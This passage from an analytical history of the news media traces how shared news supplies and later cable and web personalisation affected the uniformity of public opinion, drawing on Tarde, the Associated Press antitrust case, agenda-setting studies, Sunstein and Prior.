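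The political scientist Walter J. Shepard brought the idea to American readers in "Public Opinion", an article in the *American Journal of Sociology* (1909). The press, he wrote, had unified conversation in space and diversified it in time. People in distant towns now discussed the same subject on the same day, but they moved on to another one sooner. Tarde had already drawn this contrast in his essay on conversation, so Shepard's sentence is better evidence that the theory had spread than that it was true. Part of the article also reached students through Kimball Young's *Source Book For Social Psychology* (1927). The book expressed doubt that private endowment or government ownership would keep propaganda out of newspapers, and predicted that improvement would come at least partly from journalists themselves.

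The equation for variety can express exactly the claim in Shepard's phrase and in Mill's remark about fashion. Suppose four villages each spend a month on a different local subject. Total variety is 2 bits, and all of it is difference between people, so 2 = 0 + 2. Now suppose a national press gives all four villages the same subject and changes it every Monday. Over the month total variety is still 2 bits, but all of it is now within each person, so 2 = 2 + 0. An observer who visited for a single week would find no variety.

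The example is much simplified, since villagers with a newspaper still talked about prices and neighbours, and villagers without one had more than one subject. But it shows how a critic and a defender of the press could disagree about the same change. The critic noticed that everyone was discussing the same thing in the same week, while the defender noticed that a farmer who used to hear only local gossip had heard about four distant events in a month.

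### What Tarde thought people gained

Tarde, who was in part one of the defenders, argued that a person can be in only one crowd at a time but can belong to several publics, for example by reading a political daily and a literary review. He thought crowds were intolerant because they absorb the whole person, and he expected more tolerance, if not more scepticism, as publics gradually replaced them. He also thought two hostile publics, with blurred edges and members in common, were much less dangerous than two hostile crowds meeting in the street. He suspected that newspaper polemics even kept the peace by replacing quarrels in cafés and clubs, though he could not show how many quarrels there would have been without newspapers.

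Tarde also disagreed with Mill's view that "individuals are lost in the crowd". He thought the press gave original people an unusually good chance to spread their ideas. But this power alarmed him, because he believed that any cause, however bad, was sure to win if two or three leading journalists joined forces for it.

The tolerance Tarde hoped for depends on people following more than one publication, and by his own account they mostly did not. A person who reads one newspaper belongs to one political public, so the overlap that was supposed to soften conflict disappears. Readers try several newspapers until they find one that suits them, and editors watch subscriptions and cancellations to learn what their readers will accept. The result is a homogeneous public that a journalist can easily lead if he makes a few concessions to its prejudices. People say that the man of one book is to be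 feared, Tarde wrote, but he is nothing beside the man of one newspaper, and nearly all of us are that man. Tarde was describing selective exposure almost a century before anyone worried about personalised feeds.

He therefore expected new divisions to appear as old ones weakened. Every party, sect and profession wanted its own newspaper, and society was dividing into publics that each shared a state of mind, on top of its older divisions by religion, trade and class. Readers in Lille and Marseille could become more alike while readers of two Paris dailies became less alike.

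### From the same news to the same opinions

Mill, Tarde and the opponents of the agencies each supplied part of an argument that none of them set out in full. It has four steps:

1. Most newspapers print the same reports.
2. Readers notice the same items in them.
3. People think and talk about the same subjects.
4. They come to the same opinions on those subjects.

Any step can fail even if the ones before it hold, and the evidence gets weaker further down the list.

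The best-supported step in the argument is that newspapers shared a supply of news, since most took their distant reports from a few agencies. Yet this step matters least to Tarde, for whom each public's common source is a single newspaper and its leading writers. On his account alone, each paper's readers would grow alike, and there would be as many opinions as papers. Uniformity could spread from one public to the next only through something the papers had in common, such as agency copy.

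The idea that newspaper readers attended to the same things was mostly a guess. Tarde argued that every newspaper has a star attraction that fixes the attention of all its readers, however mixed the rest of the paper may be. But editors knew how many copies they sold, not which columns people read. Rival papers could also receive the same telegrams and lead with different ones. Park's click data from a modern news app suggest that people who receive the same items do not necessarily choose the same ones.

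The Dreyfus affair shows that newspapers could give readers in several countries the same thing to talk about. According to Tarde, it stirred people in Belgium, Prussia and Russia, and crowded other events out of French attention altogether. But it is weak evidence about ordinary weeks, when there may have been no single subject that everyone discussed.

The same affair is strong evidence against the step from shared topics to shared opinions. Papers on both sides had access to much the same Havas dispatches, yet *La Libre Parole*, Édouard Drumont's antisemitic daily, treated Dreyfus as a traitor, while *L'Aurore* printed Émile Zola's open letter accusing the army of framing him. Tarde's own theory helps to explain the split. If readers are influenced by knowing that many others share their view, the theory predicts two united camps, because readers on each side had that reassurance.

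Newspapers may still have shaped opinion inside each camp. Tarde says that antisemitism flourished in parts of France where nobody had ever seen a Jew, because people there read antisemitic papers. If he was right, personal experience cannot explain the hatred in those places. But he gives no figures, and the people who bought the papers may already have been hostile to Jews. He also says that Drumont's campaign appealed to feelings already scattered among the population and turned them into a collective force. Readers influenced newspapers too. Tarde reports that in "a famous affair" subscription figures led a great newspaper to change sides suddenly. This was probably *Le Figaro*, which stopped campaigning for Dreyfus in December 1897 after readers deserted it.

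American evidence points in a similar direction. In a 1967 study, the journalism scholar Donald Shaw examined how Wisconsin daily newspapers reported presidential campaigns between 1852 and 1916. Openly biased news declined, most sharply in the early 1880s, when the papers were also printing much more telegraph news. The decline fits the commercial interests of a news agency that sold to both parties' papers, and it suggests that Republican and Democratic readers were getting more similar accounts of the campaigns. Newspapers were changing in other ways too, so the timing does not prove that the telegraph caused the decline. Wisconsin may not have been typical, and Shaw did not measure what readers believed.

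Voters did not converge on one party. Partisan newspapers survived beside agency news, and Democratic ones backed Tilden in 1876 even though they took dispatches from the Associated Press, nicknamed the "Hayesociated Press". In the elections of 1880, 1884 and 1888, after a generation of common wire news, less than one percentage point separated the two main parties in the popular vote. These results rule out the simple claim that people who read the same dispatches end up on the same side. Both parties' voters might still have shared assumptions that no election tested, and Mill's complaint was about such habits of mind as much as about party politics. Twentieth-century research on agenda-setting would emphasise the difference between the press's influence on which issues people consider important and its influence on their opinions about those issues.

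The last step is more plausible in some conditions. If every paper carries the same slanted selection of facts and readers have nothing to compare it with, they may well reach the same mistaken conclusion, which is why Havas's request for calmer telegrams from Russia mattered. War is another such condition. Tarde described a nation in danger as one great body of feverish readers hanging on the dispatches, with classes, unions and parties seeming to vanish. But a country at war shares an enemy as well as a news supply, and he offers no way to tell which produces the unity. Mill's explanation of conformity does not depend on shared news. If people face social penalties for unusual opinions, they may keep to the usual ones however varied their reading is, and a second news agency would make little difference.

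## Newspaper chains and three television networks, 1900–1980

Will Irwin, a former newspaper reporter, weakened the news agencies' old defence that they supplied only facts. In "The American Newspaper", a 1911 series of fifteen articles in *Collier's* magazine, he argued that editorials had lost most of their influence and that newspapers now swayed readers by choosing which news to report and how prominently to print it. If he was right, an organisation that sent the same facts to hundreds of papers had more power over opinion than any editorial writer.

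Irwin thought newspapers with different owners and opposite party loyalties might leave out the same stories because they faced much the same pressures in every big city, not because publishers were plotting together. A daily newspaper had become an expensive factory that depended on advertising, so large advertisers could ask for favours. Owners who had grown rich also spent their time with other rich men and came to share their outlook. Irwin relied on cases he had collected and did not count how often any of this happened.

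### The Masses and the Associated Press

*The Masses*, a socialist magazine in New York, criticised the Associated Press more harshly. Its July 1913 issue carried a cartoon by Art Young in which a man representing the agency pours lies and suppressed facts into the reservoir that supplies a city with news. In the same issue the editor, Max Eastman, accused the agency of hiding the truth about a coal strike in West Virginia, where the governor had declared martial law and military courts were trying strikers. Eastman wrote that the agency's correspondent there was an officer of one of these courts.

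The Associated Press complained, and a New York grand jury indicted both men for criminal libel. A second indictment followed early in 1914, and the magazine's supporters held a protest meeting at Cooper Union. Prosecutors dropped the case about two years later, before it went to trial.

The way the agency gathered local news made the charge plausible. Its by-laws, as the U.S. Supreme Court later summarised them, required members to give it their district's "spontaneous" news, meaning news not produced by a paper's own special enterprise, and forbade them to give that news to any other agency or publisher. If a town had only one member, the rest of the country largely learned about a strike or a lynching there from that paper's staff. Lebovic records complaints that the agency's stories about race came from Democratic papers with local monopolies in the South, and its stories about labour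 from papers with conservative owners. A reader in Boston who bought three newspapers to compare their views of a strike could have found the same reporter's account in all three. Irwin, who wrote about the agency for *Harper's Weekly* in 1914, blamed the conservative outlook of the established publishers who ran it, not deliberate falsehood.

### Fewer rival papers and fewer owners

The number of American newspapers peaked in 1909. Advertisers preferred whichever paper reached the most readers at the lowest cost per reader, so the leading paper in each city took most of the advertising and could spend more on attracting readers. Its smaller rivals closed or merged. The journalism researchers Raymond Nixon and Jean Ward counted the results in 1961.

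| Year | Cities with a daily paper | Cities with competing dailies | Share with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1,207 | 689 | 57% |
| 1930 | 1,402 | 288 | 21% |
| 1940 | 1,426 | 181 | 13% |
| 1960 | 1,461 | 61 | 4% |

More cities had a daily newspaper in 1960 than in 1910 because many small towns had gained one, but larger towns had lost the choice between two.

Chains bought many of the surviving newspapers. Lebovic counts 63 chains in 1933, with 37 per cent of daily circulation. The share held by chains was a little under half in 1960 and more than 70 per cent by 1980, so most of the growth came after television had arrived.

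Newspapers with the same owner sometimes took different political positions. The publisher E. W. Scripps let his papers stress Republican ideas where a Democratic paper was already established, and Democratic ideas where a Republican paper was, according to Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014), in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*. William Randolph Hearst, by contrast, used his papers across the country to attack Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The chains also gave the country more original sources of news for a time. Scripps founded the United Press in 1907 and Hearst the International News Service in 1909, and both sold news to papers that the Associated Press kept out. They merged in 1958, leaving two large American agencies.

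### What a second newspaper had given readers

Gentzkow and colleagues measured how much political variety newspaper competition produced when it was still common. They studied 1,910 American cities of between 3,000 and 100,000 people in 1924. Of these, 950 had at least one daily, 338 had more than one, and only 183 had both a Republican and a Democratic paper. They classed each paper by the party it had declared for, even if it had since called itself independent, and left out papers that had never declared for either party. The count therefore misses differences of opinion within a party, and it excludes the largest cities, where many papers competed.

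Readers preferred papers that shared their politics. Where the Republican share of the vote was ten percentage points higher, the circulation of Republican papers relative to Democratic ones was about 10 per cent higher. Publishers also avoided copying a rival's politics. In towns with similar voters, a new paper was 28 percentage points less likely to be Republican if the existing paper was Republican than if it was Democratic.

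To estimate the effect of this rivalry, the economists modelled the market and simulated each publisher choosing a party as if no other paper existed. The number of cities with papers of both parties fell from 143 to 68. When they simulated one owner controlling every paper in a city, the number was 62. The model's starting figure of 143 is below the actual 183, so the halving is a better guide than the exact counts.

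Few households, however, read both sides. In the model, 22 per cent of households lived in a city with papers of both parties, but only about 3 per cent read one of each. The economists inferred the 3 per cent figure from a few readership surveys, mostly in large cities and all from later years. Even if it is too low by half, competition mainly gave Republican and Democratic neighbours different papers and did much less to vary what any one person read. When the second paper closed, those neighbours began to read the same one.

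### Associated Press v. United States

Lawyers in Roosevelt's administration wanted more newspapers, partly because they thought democracy needed them and partly because most existing publishers opposed the New Deal. They found an opportunity in Chicago, where Marshall Field III, heir to a department-store fortune, had started the *Chicago Sun* to support Roosevelt against Robert McCormick's conservative *Chicago Tribune*. The *Tribune* belonged to the Associated Press and could block the *Sun* from joining. Field complained, and in 1942 the Justice Department sued the Associated Press under the Sherman Act, the main American law against restraints of trade.

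The agency then had about 1,200 member newspapers, which accounted for 96 per cent of the circulation of morning dailies and 77 per cent of the circulation of evening dailies. Daniel Crane, a law professor, notes in a 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that of 65 morning papers with a circulation above 50,000, only the *Sun* was not a member.

The disputed rule grew out of the protest rights of 1900. In 1942, after the government had begun to investigate, the agency let a simple majority of those voting override a member's objection, which had previously taken four-fifths of all members. But under the new rules, if a member objected, the applicant had to pay 10 per cent of everything the agency had collected from the applicant's local competitors since October 1900. That came to $1,432,142.73 for a morning paper in New York and $416,631.90 in Chicago. The applicant also had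 to give up any exclusive rights to other news services and, if the local member asked, share those services on the same terms.

The Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press in June 1945 by five votes to three. Justice Hugo Black, for the majority, held that rules of this kind restrained trade on their face, whatever harm they had done so far. It made no difference that the agency had rivals or that some papers prospered without it. New papers also had difficulty turning to those rivals. In 26 cities, established papers held contracts with all three large agencies, and under the contracts with the United Press and the International News Service a new paper would have had to pay the established papers large sums. The Associated Press could still choose its members, but it could no longer let them shut out competitors or consider competition when it voted on applicants.

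The agency had argued that the First Amendment protected the press from such a law. Black replied that the amendment gave "powerful reasons to the contrary", because it assumed that the public needed information from "diverse and antagonistic sources". The Constitution protected the freedom to publish, he wrote, but not the "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing". He also noted that the only compulsion to print shown in the record came from the agency's own by-laws, which required members to publish at least some of its news.

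Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the lower court's opinion, had gone further. He doubted that a paper needed the Associated Press to succeed, but he thought the public's interest in news from many sources justified the order anyway. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed and wrote that truth and understanding "are not wares like peanuts or potatoes". Lebovic and Crane see Black's opinion as a retreat from Hand's, because Black compared news with tiles, lumber and women's clothes and judged the agency by the rules for any trade. They are right about his reason for finding a violation, which would have been enough without the First Amendment. But in the passage on "diverse and antagonistic sources", Black did more than treat the press like other businesses, and later judges and regulators have quoted the passage for that reason.

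Justice Owen Roberts, in a dissent that the Chief Justice joined, said that the members were only keeping news they had paid to produce. He argued that forcing them to sell it would turn the agency into a public utility supervised by a court, a possible first step in "the shackling of the press". Justice Frank Murphy thought the agency might have broken the law, but he wanted a full trial first. He said that governments abroad had recently used the press to corrupt public opinion, and he did not want to set a precedent for interfering with the press on thin evidence.

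Roberts also gave the best figures on how uniform the news supply was. The United Press served morning papers with 64 per cent of circulation and evening papers with 65 per cent. Since the Associated Press reached 96 per cent of morning circulation, papers with at least 60 per cent of that circulation must have taken both services. Many editors could therefore compare two accounts, which the judges in the *Inter-Ocean* case had thought impossible under the old ban on rival agencies. But Roberts added that the leading agencies mostly reported the same events and differed in how they wrote them up. His point was that papers without the Associated Press lost little. By the same reasoning, papers that added a second agency gained a check on errors more than a wider choice of subjects.

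Like the Illinois ruling of 1900, the decision helped papers that wanted the agency's report but did little for variety. Roberts feared that the order would give one agency a monopoly. It did not, though a merger in 1958 reduced the number of agencies. The *Sun* merged with another Chicago paper in 1948, and the number of cities with competing dailies kept falling. The Court had removed one obstacle to starting a newspaper, but advertisers still had strong reason to favour the largest papers.

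### The Hutchins Commission

In 1947 the Commission on Freedom of the Press, a private group, published *A Free and Responsible Press*. Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time*, had paid for most of its work. Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, chaired it. Its members were mainly academics, and none were working journalists. The commission concluded that the press had become more important to the public while a smaller proportion of people could express their opinions through it. It also concluded that the few who controlled the press had not served society well enough, and that the government would eventually regulate them if they didn't change.

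The commission recommended using antitrust law sparingly against large media companies, because it accepted that modern news was expensive to produce. It did not want to restore the small competing papers of 1910, but asked each large outlet to carry views that its owner disliked, to give a representative picture of the different groups in society, and to explain the day's events in a context that gave them meaning. Media scholars call this variety within an outlet internal pluralism. The commission had given up hope of much external pluralism, which is variety across competing outlets.

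That is a coherent answer to the fear of uniform opinion, since someone who reads one broad-minded newspaper may encounter more views than someone who reads a partisan one in a city with four. But it relied on publishers to behave well, and most of them ignored or attacked the report. Broadcasters had less choice, because from 1949 the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed radio and television stations, required them to cover controversial public issues and give time to opposing views.

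### Three newscasts at the dinner hour

The same agency had tried to increase the number of broadcasters. Its 1941 rules barred a company from running more than one radio network, so NBC had to sell one of its two, which the new owners renamed ABC. The agency's chairman, James Lawrence Fly, hoped for about six national networks, but television ended up with three. Few cities had more than three commercial stations that viewers could receive easily, so a fourth network, DuMont, could not find enough outlets and closed in the mid-1950s.

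By 1963 about nine in ten American households had a television set. The television news historian Charles Ponce de Leon, quoted in Matthews's *Pro-social media*, writes that in the mid-1960s 90 per cent of the sets in use at the dinner hour were showing one of the three network newscasts. By the mid-1970s the figure had fallen to 75 per cent.

Both percentages leave out households whose sets were off. If half of all homes had a set on at that hour, 90 per cent of those sets would amount to 45 per cent of homes. The percentages also don't measure who was watching or how closely. Many viewers had little choice, because in a town with three stations all of them might carry news at the same time. Still, by the equation for variety, three equally popular newscasts can supply at most about 1.6 bits, and less if they lead with the same stories. Some viewers also read a newspaper, but by the 1960s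 it was usually the only one in town.

This was the closest American news came to what critics of the telegraph monopoly had feared, and politicians on the right now took up the complaint that New Dealers and socialists had made about conservative publishers. In a speech in Des Moines in November 1969, Vice President Spiro Agnew said that a small group of anchormen, commentators and producers decided what tens of millions of people would learn each night. According to Barrett's *Survey of Broadcast Journalism 1969-1970*, the three networks knew what he was going to say and gave him their usual evening newscast time.

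### Small effects on votes

The 1936 election had already shown the limits of newspaper owners' power over voters. According to Lebovic, only 37 per cent of newspapers endorsed Roosevelt for re-election, but he won 46 of the 48 states.

Longer records show the same pattern as this one election, which could have been an exception because voters had their own experience of the Depression to judge by. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011), Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson compared places where newspapers opened or closed and found no evidence that partisan papers changed the parties' shares of the vote. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. A town's first newspaper raised turnout, while a second or third added much less.

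Researchers who interviewed voters during campaigns reached similar conclusions. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly questioned the same few hundred residents of Erie County, Ohio, during the election of 1940, and found that the campaign mostly strengthened preferences people already had. In the British general election of 1959, Joseph Trenaman and Denis McQuail found that television informed viewers about the issues but hardly changed their attitudes. In 1964, however, British voters with little interest in the campaign who saw more of the Liberal Party's broadcasts came to like the party better. The Liberals were a small party that these viewers probably knew little about, so a few programmes could change their opinion of it.

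### The agenda-setting study

In 1968 McCombs and Shaw, two journalism professors at the University of North Carolina, studied whether campaign news affected which issues voters thought important, rather than how they voted. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill between 18 September and 6 October, during the presidential campaign. They chose only people who had not finally decided how to vote, assuming that campaign news would affect them most. Interviewers asked each person to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying.

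Over almost the same weeks, the researchers collected news from the nine outlets that reached the town: five newspapers, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the NBC and CBS evening newscasts. They sorted stories and voters' answers into the same categories and separated major items, such as front-page leads and long television reports, from minor ones. The emphasis on each main issue in major items correlated with voters' emphasis at 0.967, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For minor items the correlation was 0.979.

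McCombs and Shaw then considered whether people had simply followed news about their own candidate. For the 45 respondents who leaned towards one of the three candidates, they compared each group's concerns with all the political news and with the news about its own side alone. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the respondents' concerns matched all the news more closely. The result matters because the candidates stressed different issues. Foreign policy made up 64 per cent of the coverage of issues on the Democratic side but only 26 per cent on the side of George Wallace, the third-party candidate, while law and order made up 23 per cent on the Democratic side and 52 per cent on Wallace's.

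The correlations are less conclusive than their size suggests, because they compare the rankings of only about five issues in one university town at one time. Voters and editors might both have been responding to the Vietnam War. McCombs and Shaw answered that hardly any voters could observe national politics except through the media, and that editors were unlikely to be following local readers, since none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. Neither argument shows whether media coverage or voters' priorities changed first, and McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove their case. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder provided better evidence of cause in 1982. They showed volunteers a week of newscasts that they had secretly edited, and people who saw extra stories about weak national defences came to consider defence more important.

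McCombs and Shaw's figure also does not confirm the fear of uniform opinion. It compares the town as a whole with the media as a whole, so it does not show that individual voters had the same concerns. If half the news were about Vietnam and half about crime, and half the town worried only about Vietnam and the other half only about crime, the match would be perfect, yet voters from different halves would share no concerns. McCombs and Shaw said that later research would have to compare each person's attitudes with that person's own use of the media.

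The nine outlets in the study agreed most on major stories, which McCombs and Shaw attributed largely to the wire services that newspapers and television both relied on. Editors' choices differed more on minor stories, where a paper had room for only about 15 per cent of the material it received. The shared agency copy therefore probably had most influence on which few subjects everyone covered.

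*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how researchers have since widened the idea from the importance of issues to the qualities that the media attach to issues and candidates. If news can persuade people that a candidate's honesty matters more than his experience, telling them what to think about is not so different from telling them what to think.

### A narrow range of views and a divided public

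The argument that common news leads to common opinions has four steps. The network years give the most support to the step about shared subjects and the least to the step about shared opinions. Richard Nixon won the 1968 presidential election with 43.4 per cent of the vote to Hubert Humphrey's 42.7 and George Wallace's 13.5, although supporters of all three had been hearing about Vietnam and law and order from much the same sources.

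The parties were less hostile to each other in the years of shared network newscasts than they later became, and some observers credit the newscasts. The newscasts may have helped, but the overlap between the parties in Congress began before television. Voting records show that it was already heavy in the late 1930s, largely because conservative Southern Democrats often voted with Republicans.

It is much easier to show that the range of *reported* views was narrow. Ponce de Leon argues that the networks relied overwhelmingly on politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for important organisations, which created the illusion that everyone who mattered held views within a small range. Reporters who went outside that range took a risk. Matthews cites Howard K. Smith, whom CBS dismissed in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, the activists who rode buses through the South to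 challenge segregation. Many Americans agreed with Smith and many strongly opposed him, so the limits on what he could say on air were a poor measure of how far Americans agreed with one another.

The same gap appeared during the Vietnam War. Daniel Hallin's study of network coverage, *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), found that critics of the war got much more airtime once politicians in Washington began to disagree openly about it, especially after the Tet offensive of early 1968. Americans were already divided before Tet. In October 1967 a Gallup poll found that 47 per cent thought sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake and 44 per cent did not.

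## Cable, the web and the new fear of separate audiences, 1980–2011

The Cable News Network, the first American channel to carry nothing but news, went on the air in June 1980. By the end of the decade more than half of American homes paid for cable television. A family that once chose among three newscasts at dinner time could now watch the news at midnight, or watch films all evening and see no news. By the mid-1990s some writers were warning that people would soon have too little in common, and a few missed the days of the three networks.

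### From scarce channels to scarce attention

A newspaper or television network spends much the same on its product whether its audience is small or large, so it does best with material that appeals to as many people as possible. Stratechery's *Aggregator’s AI Risk*, an essay in a technology business newsletter, traces this to the first printers, who had to pay for writing and typesetting before they sold a copy and so preferred popular books. Broadcasters had another reason to aim at everybody, because licences were scarce and most cities had only about three stations.

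An example using the kind of arithmetic that the economist Peter Steiner applied to radio in 1952 shows why scarcity mattered. In a market of 100 viewers, 70 will watch only entertainment, 18 only sport and 12 only news, and advertisers pay a fixed price per viewer. Three channels that all show entertainment get about 23 viewers each, and any of them would lose viewers by switching. A fourth channel would get 17.5 viewers with entertainment and 18 with sport, so it shows sport. The fifth and sixth get more viewers with entertainment, and the seventh is the first to get the most with news.

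The three networks showed news even though, on this reasoning, they should have shown none. One reason was that the government expected licensed stations to serve the public interest. All three also aired their newscasts at about the same hour, so none of them lost many viewers to a rival's comedy.

Cable made room for the seventh channel and dozens more, many of which also collected subscription fees. In 1987 the Federal Communications Commission stopped requiring broadcasters to give time to opposing views, partly because it thought the public now had enough outlets. The web then cut the cost of reaching one more reader to almost nothing for newspapers and bloggers alike.

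Readers' time did not grow to match the number of pages. *Electronic Communities* (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1997) estimated that someone who read a page every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than five years to read what the search engine AltaVista added each month. A publisher could therefore make a living from a narrow taste that rivals ignored, and a company that helped people find things could earn far more. Readers spread across many publishers, but as Stratechery points out, they all started at Google, and the advertising money followed them there. The number of outlets grew enormously, while a few companies came to decide which ones people found.

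### Negroponte's Daily Me

In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, welcomed the idea of separate news for each reader. He suggested that a reader might pay the *Boston Globe* more for ten pages than for a hundred if they were the right ten. This "Daily Me" would mix headline news with items about the reader's acquaintances and places the reader was about to visit.

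He did not expect people to want the Daily Me all the time. On Sunday afternoons they might prefer a "Daily Us", full of things they hadn't known would interest them. He imagined a knob for turning personalisation up or down, and a slider that moved public affairs stories from the political left to the right. Later critics paid much more attention to the Daily Me than to the Daily Us.

Opponents of the news agencies had objected to many newspapers sharing one supplier. Negroponte's scheme could keep a single supplier and vary only the selection of stories for each reader. In one version, *The New York Times* would send everybody perhaps five thousand stories, and software in the home would choose a few of them. Subscribers could then read different papers from the same newsroom.

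Negroponte also predicted that newspapers would know much more about their readers and that companies would pay to reach only the people about to buy their products, according to a paraphrase in a 1993 *InfoWorld* column recorded by Elon University. Publishers could build an electronic model of each reader with the reader's help or by watching what the reader did. Readers who are only watched may not know how their paper was chosen, as they would if they had set a knob themselves.

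### How cheaper communication can separate people

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, then at MIT's business school, asked whether the internet would create a "global village" or "cyberbalkans". In their model, each person starts out knowing one topic and can keep up with only a limited number of contacts. A person's knowledge profile lists how much they know about each topic, including what their contacts contribute. The similarity of two people is the cosine of the angle between their profiles, which is 1 when they know the same topics in the same proportions and 0 when they have no topic in common.

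In a village with one butcher, one baker and one brewer, each has time for two contacts. They talk to one another, so each has one unit of knowledge about meat, one about bread and one about beer, and their similarity is 1. The internet then lets each of them talk to two people in the same trade instead. The baker now has three units about bread, the butcher has three about meat, neither has any about anything else, and their similarity is 0. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson worked through a less tidy case with twelve people and three topics, in which average similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.27.

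The average similarity is 0.27 because 18 of the 66 pairs among the twelve people share a speciality and have a similarity of 1, while the other 48 have a similarity of 0. The average was also 0.27 when none of the twelve could communicate. By this measure, worldwide access left them as unlike one another as they had been in isolation, although each knew more about their own subject.

The result depends on limited attention. If everyone could keep up with everyone else, all profiles would be identical and similarity would be 1. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson called that outcome a global village and found it attractive, but Mill would have seen it as the sameness he feared.

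It also depends on what people want. Suppose each person makes C contacts at random among T equally common topics. The similarity of two people with different specialities is then about

(C² + 2C) / (C² + 2C + T)

With two contacts and three topics, the figure is 8/11, or 0.73. If everyone reserves one of the two contacts for someone of their own kind, it falls to 0.29, and if they reserve both, it falls to 0. (The paper's own formula gives 0.5 when one contact is reserved, because it leaves out what the like-minded contact adds, but it also shows a fall.) Giving people more contacts does not help if they use the extra ones for their own kind.

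The internet therefore lets people separate when their tastes are narrower than their surroundings, and mix more when their tastes are broader. A curious person in a village with little variety can find more of it online. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson said that fragmentation was not inevitable, but they did not measure which kind of taste was more common. They cited a study of four leading economics journals, in which the share of articles with co-authors from different states or countries rose from 4.6 per cent in the 1960s to 27.6 per cent in the 1990s. This shows that economists were working with more distant colleagues, but not that they had stopped talking to nearby scholars in other fields.

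In the model, as Mill assumed, better communication puts distant people under the same influences, but neighbours may grow apart in the process, much as Tarde had expected of people who read rival newspapers. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson also worried that feedback could narrow people's tastes, so that a wine lover who can find exactly what he wants ends up interested only in fine burgundies. They noted that software might filter information for people without their knowledge.

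### Sunstein on shared experience and chance encounters

Sunstein made the political case in his book *Republic.com* (2001) and in a shorter essay, *Democracy and the Internet* (2001). In the essay, he argued that freedom from censorship is not enough for a democracy with a diverse population, because people also need to come across topics and opinions they did not choose, and most of them need to share some experiences.

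He compared newspapers and broadcasters to public streets. American courts require governments to keep streets and parks open to speakers, so a person walking to work may meet a protester they would never have sought out. Similarly, someone leafing through *Time* might read about endangered species in Madagascar and begin to care about them. Someone who had ordered only football news would never see the article.

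Unlike Vice President Agnew, Sunstein saw a benefit in the networks' newscasts, whose lead story had given millions of people a common reference point. He also observed that many people find a presidential debate worth watching because others are watching. Tarde had noticed the same pleasure in newspaper readers and feared its effect on their judgement, but Sunstein called shared experience a "social glue".

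He kept the old belief that people who hear the same things come to think alike, but applied it to groups instead of the whole nation, and even cited Mill on unthinking conformity. His main evidence was group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean one way to become more extreme after discussing a subject together. In one experiment, moderately feminist women became more strongly feminist. Psychologists offer two explanations. Group members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they adjust their views so that the others will think well of them. The effect is stronger when members think of themselves as a group.

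These experiments, from more than a dozen countries, are good evidence of what happens in like-minded discussions, but they provide little evidence of how often internet users had such discussions or whether they heard other views elsewhere. Sunstein's evidence on that point was weaker. He quoted the head of the search engine Excite, who said that 43 per cent of its users had personalised their pages, but a user could do that by adding the local weather. He also reported that more than half of the ten television programmes most popular with Black Americans were among the ten least popular with white Americans. That is a large difference, but it arose from ordinary television viewing, without online personalisation.

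His proposals were mild. Political websites might link to their opponents, and the most popular sites might link to serious discussion of public issues. He preferred voluntary action and was not sure any remedy would be worthwhile.

### Who belonged to the common audience

Several critics doubted that audiences had been as shared in the past as Sunstein thought. In a 2001 exchange in the *Boston Review*, the sociologist Michael Schudson replied that a century earlier Democrats could much more easily wall themselves off from Republicans, and Protestants from Catholics. He thought school, sport and daily life now gave Americans more in common, and that the media contributed only modestly to this. The sociologist Ronald Jacobs added that militias and white supremacists had recruited successfully before the internet.

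In 1924, Republican and Democratic neighbours often read different newspapers, which supports Schudson. The network audience of the 1960s was therefore a poor baseline, because it came from a shortage of channels that lasted only a few decades.

In *Whose Republic?* (2002), the legal scholar Anupam Chander argued that the mass media had given members of minorities a "Daily Them", a picture of society centred on its dominant members, with an occasional distorted portrait of everyone else. Sunstein's book had suggested that Israel's former policy of having a single television channel helped democracy by giving everybody the same subjects to discuss. Chander wondered whether Muslim and Christian Israelis would agree that those were their subjects. For such viewers, a separate channel or website could be the first place where they took part in public life.

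Sunstein may still be right that a country needs some common ground, but Chander's argument weakens the idea that a return to the old audience would supply it. Chander also noted that web filters of the time matched keywords and could not recognise a political viewpoint, so a newspaper that carried only views its reader agreed with was still some way off.

### What viewers did with more choice

Cable let researchers study the effects of choice before personalising software could have had much influence. The political scientist Markus Prior, in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005), started from a theory that the network television executive Paul Klein had called the "least objectionable program". According to this theory, people first decided to watch television and then picked whatever bothered them least. When there were only three networks, many viewers therefore saw the news because the set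 was on and nothing else was showing, and they learned some politics anyway.

To find out what happened when viewers could avoid the news, Prior arranged a survey of 2,358 randomly selected Americans in early 2002 and questioned 1,650 of them again in April 2003. Respondents ranked their four favourite kinds of programme from a list of ten and marked any they disliked. Only 5 per cent put news first, and half neither ranked it nor marked it as disliked. Prior then compared how much people knew about politics in 2003, allowing for what they had known in 2002.

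Liking news made little difference to what people knew if they had neither cable nor home internet access, but among people with both, those who liked news best knew about 27 per cent more than those who disliked it. The difference between the most and least educated was only about 9 per cent.

Voting followed the same pattern. Thirty per cent of people ranked news among their top three kinds of programme, and for them, having both cable and the internet raised the estimated chance of voting from about 0.65 to 0.82. For the slightly more than half who were indifferent to news or disliked it, having both lowered the estimated chance from about 0.69 to 0.64.

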